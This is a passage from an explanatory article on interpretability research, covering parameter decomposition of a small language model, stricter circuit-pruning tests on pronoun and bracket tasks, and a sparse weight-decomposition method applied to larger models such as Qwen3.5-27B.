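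They then found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect, making the dense model more likely to predict a colon after "return True", as if the line had been "while True".

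The dense model therefore has directions that carry these distinctions and affect its answers. The experiment doesn't show that the dense model computes them with as few parts as the sparse model does. The sparse model had to match the dense model's activations and outputs, but it could produce them through quite different connections. The bridges also cover only two changes in one small model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

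### Splitting an ordinary model's weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary model into parts. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version in 2025, and researchers tested the early versions mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies a newer version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

The method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up almost exactly to the original, and it doesn't require anyone to name a task first. Each piece measures how far the incoming activation extends in one direction and outputs a proportional amount in another. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token, and training keeps the number of those pieces low.

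The method also guards against the kind of error Drori found. Suppose one piece raises an answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so ordinary pruning could discard them as irrelevant, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5, which shows that both matter. Parameter decomposition therefore requires that any combination of the pieces it marks as unimportant can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the score. Trying every combination would take too long, so training tests random combinations and searches for especially damaging ones.

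The researchers found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. In separate runs, they varied the number of pieces available by a factor of eight, but the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the pieces reflect something about the model, since a method that just produced more specialised pieces would have used more of them when more were available.

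The decomposition is far from complete. When only the important pieces were kept, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces found some that changed the model's predictions moderately, and a longer search found some that ruined them.

The pieces also provide stronger evidence that some computations span multiple attention heads. One piece helps determine which tokens the heads in the second attention layer attend to. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and its interaction with one other piece accounted for this attention in several heads.

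### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning reduces the circuit to six pieces on two paths. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns. With these six pieces alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

The six-piece explanation fails the stricter test. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch the other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A circuit chosen to withstand such changes needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six pieces can produce "her" on their own, but many others keep the model from producing a different word.

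The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit at the same token positions, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44. The shared pieces include those that respond to the verb, but the prince circuit lacks the path that carries femaleness. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces that ordinary pruning had found for the prince, the model output "his", so male pronouns may be its default.

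Ordinary pruning can mislead researchers about which parts of a model matter. In one bracket task, the intact model gave the closing bracket in "<u, v>" a probability of 0.547, and removing certain attention pieces lowered this to 0.015. But when the researchers kept only the 158-piece circuit for this task and removed the same pieces from it, the probability stayed close to 1. Tests on the isolated circuit alone would have suggested that those pieces didn't matter.

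Some pieces are specific enough to edit. The researchers changed one piece's output at the start of an emoticon so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The edit had fewer side effects on general text than fine-tuning on 10 examples, but more than fine-tuning on 947. They chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal only with them, so this is a best case for editing.

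According to a comment on *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token. It would therefore be least able to separate the parts that every task needs.

### Cheaper pieces in larger models

The decomposed model is tiny, and the researchers traced only a few of its predictions. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

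A cheaper method has reached much larger models. In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a weight matrix *W* as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers choose *A* and *B* so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as *W* on a small sample of text. They don't train a second network to select the units, and they use less than 1% as much data as methods that do.

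They replaced a single MLP matrix in each of several models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion weights. They then ranked the units by their estimated effect on tasks such as the Mary-and-John sentences. For a given level of necessity or sufficiency, their circuits had fewer units and connections than those from other methods. They compared their method with a modified version of parameter decomposition, because the original did not reproduce a single matrix closely enough.

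In GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once. Small errors in each matrix add up across the model, so they had to retrain the nonzero values. In Qwen3.5-27B, only one matrix was replaced, so a small circuit there describes how one step contributes to a task. The rest of the computation may still be spread across thousands of parts.

This method is less demanding than parameter decomposition. The researchers choose the tasks in advance and replace all the units outside a circuit with their averages, so opposing effects could cancel out unnoticed. A matrix can also have many different sparse approximations, so finding a compact one shows that few connections are enough to imitate the matrix, but the trained model may not divide its work in the same way.
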